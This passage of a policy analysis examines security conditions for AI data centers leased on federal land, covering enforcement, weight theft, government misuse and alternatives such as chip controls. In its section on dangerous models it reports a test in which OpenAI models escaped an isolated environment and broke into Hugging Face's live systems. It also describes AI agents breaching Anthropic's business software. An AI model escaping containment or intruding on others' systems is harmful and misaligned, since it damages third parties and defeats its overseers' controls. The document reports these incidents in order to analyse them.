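A lessee that has borrowed heavily has less to lose from revocation than the size of the site suggests, because most of the money at risk is its lenders'. To preserve the deterrent, an agency could require the lessee to keep a minimum share of its own money in the project.

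Few lessees would believe there was even a 39 percent chance that the government would revoke a lease over one customer. The Air Force took five years to recover 8.3 empty acres at Kirtland, and the Army gave up on an unrenovated building at Fort Sam Houston. A working data center would be harder to take back because it would have lenders, hundreds of employees and a link to the base's emergency power. The example's $2 billion is also not unusually large for a base, given the investments that Bloomberg Government reported for Fort Bliss and Dugway.

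A threat to end the lease is more believable when the breach is more serious. The president forced MineOne off its land near the missile base in Wyoming, though that site was small. An agency might also end a lease if a hostile government had taken control of the lessee. If the lessee serves a barred customer or files a false report, the agency should rely on frequent checks, immediate disconnection, repayment of the profit and a ban on new customers. These measures are milder, but officials can carry them out without closing the site.

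### Written rules on who does what

A security failure may happen while the parties are already fighting over something else. At a workshop for RAND's siting study, 14 people from the federal government and industry used RAND's Day After exercise to work through an imagined crisis at a federally approved data center. In the scenario, opposition from residents, lawsuits and disputes over infrastructure grew into overlapping legal, political and security problems that threatened the project.

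An exercise with 14 participants can't show how often this would happen, and its scenario shaped the result. But it does identify problems that a lease may not address. For example, an agency facing a lawsuit over water might delay a security order because its lawyers fear the order will look like retaliation. The lessee might also blame the agency for a power failure and stop sharing records.

RAND recommends formal guidelines for these partnerships, covering local engagement, the division of risk, security responsibilities and decommissioning. For a lease, the most useful part would be a short schedule of duties with the office responsible for each. It should identify who can order a disconnection at night, who calls the police or the Federal Bureau of Investigation, who preserves the logs, and who tells customers and lenders. It should also list the orders the lessee must obey while a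 dispute is in court.

The landlord agency and the lessee should rehearse the schedule before the first chips arrive and once a year after that. One exercise could start with a suspected theft of model weights on a weekend, when the operator's security chief can't be reached and the base has just lost grid power. The lessee would have to stop data from leaving without shutting down the generators that supply the base.

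## Misuse that lease conditions do not prevent

Enforcement only works against someone who has broken the lease. Even if a landlord agency gets every condition described so far, including customer checks, resident inspectors and remedies that the lenders accept, serious misuse could still happen without a breach, or through people the agency can't reach. The table shows how the finished lease would apply in five cases.

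| Case | Clauses that apply | Who would notice | Remedy | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes model weights through office software, far from the site | Security standard, limit on outgoing data, incident reports | The AI developer, if anyone | Disconnecting the site's links | The thief keeps the copy |
| A permitted AI developer trains a dangerous model | Training-run reports; model testing, if the agency obtained it | The developer, testers or a victim | Suspension at the site | The developer can run the model elsewhere |
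| A company moves the work to private land | Rule on linked sites | The agency may see usage fall | Usually none, because moving is legal | The same work, without the conditions |
| The landlord government misuses the site | Almost none | Site staff, inspectors general, Congress | Lawsuits or new laws | Unknown, if the work is secret |
| A new administration drops the conditions | Rules on amending the lease | The lessee | None without a statute | Everything the conditions covered |

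### Theft that never touches the site

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral reported that it had broken into Anthropic's business systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers had tried for a few days and failed. Cathedral then switched to AI agents, which got in within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic uses for sales and personnel. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that the agents reached salaries, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's most advanced models.

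Anthropic says that nobody reached its source code or model weights and that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Both companies have an interest in how the incident is described, since Cathedral sells AI security services and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares.

A real thief could have used the same access as a first step. Internal messages can show which employees have access to the weights, and an attacker could then try to steal their logins. In July, three researchers from Hacktron AI went further at OpenAI, according to Infobae. They started with a malicious image on a public developer forum and reached the internal code repository in under 72 hours. They spent less than $3,000 on AI, below the $10,000 budget that RAND's scale assigns to a professional hacker working alone.

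Developers usually keep copies of a model's weights at every data center that serves the model, and a thief would look for the copy with the weakest protection. The lease would help if the only complete copy were on the site. With outgoing traffic capped at 10 megabits a second, a thief with 12 hours could remove about 5 percent of a one-terabyte model. The flow-down clause also doesn't cover the company that makes the personnel software, because that company has no computers on the site and no contract with anyone who does.

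After such a theft, the agency could disconnect the site and call the Federal Bureau of Investigation. Ending the lease would mostly punish a lessee that had done nothing wrong. A drafter can reduce the risk by requiring the AI developer to keep any account that can open the weights separate from the accounts its staff use for email and office software. The hired attackers who test the site each year should also start from the office software, as Cathedral did. Hacktron's costs suggest this test would be cheap.

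### A dangerous model from a permitted developer

Customer checks verify an AI developer's identity, but they can't show what its next model will be able to do. The compute access clause forbids anyone to use the site to develop mass-casualty weapons or attack other people's computers. A developer that trains a general-purpose model to write software complies with this clause, even if the model turns out to be very good at finding ways to hack into power grids. The developer's training-run report would look like any other leading developer's.

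Models can also do harm that nobody intended. The Record describes a test in which OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated environment. They then used stolen credentials and a second unknown flaw to break into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face raised the alarm, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that it was responsible. Anthropic's models also reached the internet during tests, through a path that someone had accidentally left open, and mistook what they found there for part of the exercise.

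At a leased site, the landlord agency would probably have learned of such an attack from the victim or the news. OpenAI could also have argued that nobody "used" the computers to attack anyone, because no person chose the target. The clause should therefore cover attacks by any model running on the site, whatever its developer intended, and require the developer to stop the model and report the attack within 24 hours.

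Suspension is a weaker threat against a very large customer. OpenAI has agreed to take about 8 gigawatts at Portsmouth, so cutting it off would idle most of the campus and leave SB Energy without the income it needs to repay its lenders. OpenAI could run the same model in another data center during the suspension.

### Moving the work to private land

A company that dislikes a lease condition can do the restricted work elsewhere, and at Portsmouth it might be able to do it on adjoining private land. The Department of Energy's *CX-270956* (2026) records a lease of about 189 acres there for AI and cloud data centers. SB Energy's permitting notice put the complex on 2,700 acres of private land, while an application it filed in May gave about 1,016 acres, according to WOUB, the public broadcaster in southeastern Ohio. The federal Permitting Dashboard lists two data center buildings on about 1,300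 private acres.

SB Energy told WOUB that it would build on both the federal and the private land but had not decided how much to build on each. In August it was unclear whether even OpenAI's first buildings would be on federal land (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*).

A promise to apply the lease terms across the whole campus would cover the neighboring parcels but not the AI developer's data centers in other states. Few companies would let one landlord set the rules for all their data centers. The agency might notice customers' chip-hours falling in a quarterly report, but it couldn't easily tell whether a customer had gone bankrupt or moved its work to another state.

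The power supply gives the Energy Department some leverage. WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* places 9.2 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation on the old enrichment site. The department could require every data center that buys electricity from a plant on federal land to meet the security terms, even if the data center is on a private parcel. SB Energy may be able to avoid this requirement, since its permit applications also show power plants on private land, according to Forster.

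### Misuse by the government itself

The conditions described so far rely on the landlord to prevent misuse, but the landlord can also use the computers. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Army will receive a dedicated share of each data center's computing power in exchange for the lease, for AI-driven weapons and decision-making systems. Much of that work may be proper, but the Army could also use the same machines to search Americans' private records without a warrant, or to choose targets with too little human review.

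Officials could also misuse the powers the lease gives them. They might look through customer files to see which newspapers rent computers, or refuse a customer because of its politics and call it a national security decision.

Under the compute access clause, "no one" may use the site for the prohibited purposes. That formally includes the Army, but the Army would also be the party enforcing the clause. Technicians might notice a violation, but those on the classified side of a campus could go to prison for describing it publicly. The lessee could sue if the government broke the lease, but it might be reluctant to sue its own landlord. The more realistic checks are inspectors general, the courts and Congress.

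In July 2026 lawmakers sought briefings before construction and annual reports on military data centers, according to Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026). Their main concern was the effects on nearby communities, but an annual report could also cover how the government uses its share of the computers. The lease itself can limit the use of customer files to checking compliance. The operator could also keep a log of the government's jobs for the department's inspector general.

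#### The landlord's conflict of interest

The government also has reasons to overlook misuse by its tenants. The Army would receive rent, emergency power and computing time from the company it would have to discipline. The Army has already argued against a ban on Chinese components, partly on the grounds that the ban would drive investors away.

At Portsmouth the conflict extends to the cabinet. The secretaries of commerce and energy, Howard Lutnick and Chris Wright, have both been closely involved in the project, according to Hindustan Times. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reports that US officials say Japan is funding the power plants under a trade deal. A serious dispute with SB Energy could therefore become a diplomatic problem. Lutnick's department also runs export controls and the center that would be the natural choice to test OpenAI's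 models. An employee there who found a serious fault would be bringing bad news to a secretary who, according to Latitude Media, called the project "the largest bet on a construction facility ever made."

An agency can reduce the conflict of interest by dividing the work. The real estate office could negotiate the rent, and a security agency that receives none of it could decide on customers, waivers and penalties. Each waiver should go to Congress in writing. The division would help less if the president wanted a project to succeed, since both offices answer to the White House.

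### An administration that drops the conditions

A lease is harder to undo than an executive order, because the lessee's duties remain in force when a president revokes the policy behind them. But an agency can agree to amend a lease, and most lessees would accept an amendment that reduced their duties. The agency can also stop inspecting without changing the lease.

Customers, neighbors and the public haven't signed the lease and would have trouble challenging either decision. The law on damages makes this worse because agencies face a financial risk mainly when they tighten the terms. Under the *Winstar* decision, a lessee may have a claim if the tightening breaks the government's promises, but usually nobody has a claim if the government loosens the terms.

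The lease could prevent any amendment that weakens a security term from taking effect until 90 days after the agency has published it and notified Congress. A later secretary could remove that rule too, but would have to do so publicly. Congress would have to put a minimum standard in a statute to keep it in force when both the agency and the lessee want to drop it.

Lenders are likely to worry more about an administration that is hostile to data centers. In August 2025 the Interior Department stopped work on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm on a federal lease, when it was about 80 percent complete. The department cited national security among other reasons, and a judge let work resume a month later. An article in Latitude Media warned that attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk too. Lenders will probably raise this example if a landlord agency wants to keep the power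 to revoke a lease on national security grounds. That power is easier to defend if the lease requires written reasons and compensation.

### How much computing capacity the leases could cover

Almost no commercial AI capacity appears to be running on leased federal land as of early December 2026. Portsmouth is under construction, and the other large projects are still in negotiation or planning. The main AI-capable machines on public land are the government's own supercomputers. The three largest, at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore, together draw about 90 megawatts, equal to about 0.6 percent of the 15.7 gigawatts of computing load that Epoch AI counts at the 99 AI data centers it covers.

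The planned sites are much larger. CRE Daily's *Data Center Development Accelerates on Army Bases* gives 2.5 to 3 gigawatts for Fort Bliss and 1 gigawatt for Dugway. The table's figures for SB Energy are calculated as if its 10 gigawatts were spread evenly over the 189 federal acres and either 1,016 or 2,700 private acres.

| Site | Planned power | Likely amount on public land |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | 10 GW | 0.7–1.6 GW |
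| Fort Bliss | 2.5–3 GW | 2.5–3 GW |
| Paducah | 1.8 GW | 1.8 GW |
| Dugway | 1 GW | 1 GW |
| Total | 15.3–15.8 GW | 6–7.4 GW |

The Portsmouth figure could be too low, because the Energy Department calls the 189 acres "Batch 1" and may lease more. The table leaves out Savannah River, the pending applications on Bureau of Land Management (BLM) land and the Army's nine new sites, for which no companies have been chosen yet.

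Companies won't build everything they have announced. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), which tracks more than 350 large projects, expects them to use only about a quarter of their planned power. At that rate, the public sites would use 1.5 to 1.9 gigawatts. The plans for Fort Bliss, for example, are uncertain because in April the Army was still reviewing where the site's power would come from, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

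The world total is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. Paducah is planned for completion in 2032, according to *Brookfield, NextEra To Build $100 Billion AI Hub* (Kimani, 2026). If the world total has reached 100 gigawatts by then, an assumption that may be low, public land would hold about 2 percent of it at Uptime's rate, and 6 or 7 percent if companies built everything in the right-hand column. Even if all of Portsmouth were on federal land and every project were completed, the share would be about 16 percent.

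A small share of the total could still include some of the most important training clusters. If the Fort Bliss site draws 3 gigawatts, perhaps 2.1 to 2.5 gigawatts would go to its computers, about as much as at the largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks. Strict lease terms there could cover a large part of one leading developer's training, but nearly all other AI work would continue under whatever rules apply to private land.

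### Bargaining power in 2026

The military's first offers had mixed results in 2025, but finding private sites has since become harder. According to Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026), more than 350,000 people signed a petition against a data center beside the Nashville Zoo, and Seattle officials moved to ban new large data centers for a year. In a Bowling Green State University poll of 1,000 likely Ohio voters, reported by WCPO, 75 percent said they would oppose a data center in their community.

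Building on public land can avoid some of this opposition, and SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) describes overcoming it as one of the administration's aims. In Boulder City, Nevada, the planning commission turned against the Townsite data center in May. Common Dreams' *Federal Panel Halts What Would Be First Data Center on Public Lands* reports that BLM then approved the same project on neighboring federal land.

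The company gained little from the move. After the Interior Department's appeals board suspended the project, BLM withdrew its approval so it could reconsider the project, according to KTNV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules*. Projects on military bases face local opposition too. Escobar (2026), whose congressional district includes Fort Bliss, wrote to the Army secretary about residents' concerns over the project there, including its security implications. The Army's November request requires data center bidders to assess likely opposition and explain how they will respond (National Law Review).

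If federal land did save time, companies could afford quite strict terms. Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus has about 84,000 chips. With every chip rented at the $3 per hour assumed earlier, it would take in $1.1 billion in six months. A lessee that kept 40 percent of that after running costs could pay the $440 million for hardening the building, the figure from an earlier example, by opening six months sooner. If the environmental review took up those six months, the lessee would have the extra cost without the extra income.

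Financing limits the lease terms an agency can ask for. Kimani describes banks that spent more than six months trying to sell construction debt for the Stargate campuses in Texas and Wisconsin before selling it at a discount. Lenders that are already cautious will want more in return for accepting broad termination rights.

An agency can also decline to lease. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the Energy Department is not accepting the private proposals it solicited for Oak Ridge and has shifted its attention to Ohio and Kentucky. This gives bidders at other sites some reason to believe an agency that says it may walk away. The option works best before cabinet secretaries have publicly committed to a project by holding a groundbreaking ceremony.

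### The case for leases, and the trade of permits for security

Leases let the government act under existing law. Congress had still not passed the Remote Access Security Act by mid-November, but the Army could add a clause excluding barred customers to its next sample lease. A lease can also include requirements that would be hard to write into a general law, such as a specific wall around one training hall.

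The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a broader bargain in its *Compute in America* series, which began in 2024. The government would help companies quickly get permits and power for very large AI data centers, and in return the companies would meet strong security standards. President Biden's January 2025 order followed similar reasoning. The bargain suits both sides because delay is expensive for the companies and the government can shorten some of its own reviews without giving up much.

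The strongest argument for this approach is that it would test the standards before anyone imposed them more widely. Two or three sites could show what strong protection costs, how much it slows researchers down, and which measures people quietly ignore. Insurers and large customers might then ask for the same measures on private land. If the tests went badly, the government would have made an expensive mistake at only two or three sites.

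But the government has already given away faster permits, which it could have traded for security commitments. SB Energy got a permit timetable for its private land at Portsmouth without a lease, and President Trump's July 2025 order speeds up permits without requiring security measures in return. Agencies can now offer mainly land and a way around local rules. The president could restore the bargain by making security commitments a condition of fast-track permitting on any land, or of federal loans and grants where the law allows. This would reach far more of the industry than the leases do.

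### General law and controls on chips

A general law would apply wherever a company operated, so a developer could not avoid a duty to test its models by moving from Ohio to Texas. Its American competitors would bear the same cost, so no landlord would lose bidders because of the requirement. California's 2025 law on frontier AI takes this approach. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and generally to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, regardless of who owns the land they use. A federal statute could also set penalties without raising the objections courts have to punitive clauses in contracts, and a new administration couldn't repeal it alone.

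The main objection is that rules take time to make. The 2024 proposal on identifying cloud customers, for example, apparently never became a final rule. Lawmakers also have to write rules that suit both a startup and a 10-gigawatt campus, and a rule that names today's technology may be obsolete before it takes effect. Leases signed in 2027 could provide some protection in the meantime.

Controls built into the chips could work without a landlord or much cooperation from the operator. The simplest would verify location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 20 milliseconds means the chip is within 3,000 kilometers of the server, or about 2,000 if the message went through optical fiber. The Chip Security Act, as proposed in 2025, would require location checks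 for advanced chips sold abroad.

Location checks would help find smuggled chips, but they wouldn't reveal that a barred company was renting a chip in Utah, because the chip would be where it was supposed to be. More ambitious designs would restrict a chip to licensed work or have it report the size of a training run. Millions of existing chips lack these features, and foreign buyers may avoid hardware that the U.S. government can restrict remotely. Such controls would also give the government a new power over every customer's computers, which makes them a poor safeguard against misuse by the government itself.

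Neither lease conditions nor a general law would have kept Cathedral's agents out of Anthropic's personnel software. A general law could at least require every AI developer to separate its office systems from its weights, including the many developers that will never rent space on a military base.

### The proposal to ban these sites

Representative Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, opposes all such leases. Her No AI Data Centers on Federal Lands Act, introduced on July 23, 2026, would permanently ban large AI data centers and their supporting infrastructure on land that the United States owns or manages, including bases. The Office of Rep. Rashida Tlaib's *Rep. Tlaib introduces a bill to ban AI data centers* (2026) says the bill would also require the removal of companies' existing sites and cleanup of the land. The Center for Biological Diversity and Food & Water Watch are among the bill's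 supporters.

Tlaib's reasons are mostly pollution, water and electricity bills, but she also objects to the military handing decisions to technology companies. Unlike lease terms, a ban would end the arrangement in which an army collects rent and computing time from a company it is supposed to police. It would also remove the risk to the host base and spare a future government from having to evict a tenant with billions of dollars of equipment.

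It would do little about the other forms of misuse. Companies would build on private land, free of lease conditions, and the Pentagon could still buy computing time there. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium would avoid this problem by covering AI data centers everywhere, but Fortune (2026) reports that most lawmakers in both parties have rejected the idea.

Tlaib's bill had five cosponsors when she introduced it. According to Mother Jones, Republican appropriators had already rejected an earlier version offered as an amendment to a defense spending bill. The bill lapses in early January unless this Congress passes it.

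In *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also proposes barring private data centers from federal land but allowing public ones. Public research institutions would own and run them, and nobody could use them for weapons research, predictive policing or immigration enforcement. Public ownership would give the government direct control over customers and security, and the limits on use would address government misuse more directly than any lease does. The difficulty is cost, since one gigawatt comes to about $41 billion by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, more than four times the National Science Foundation's annual spending.
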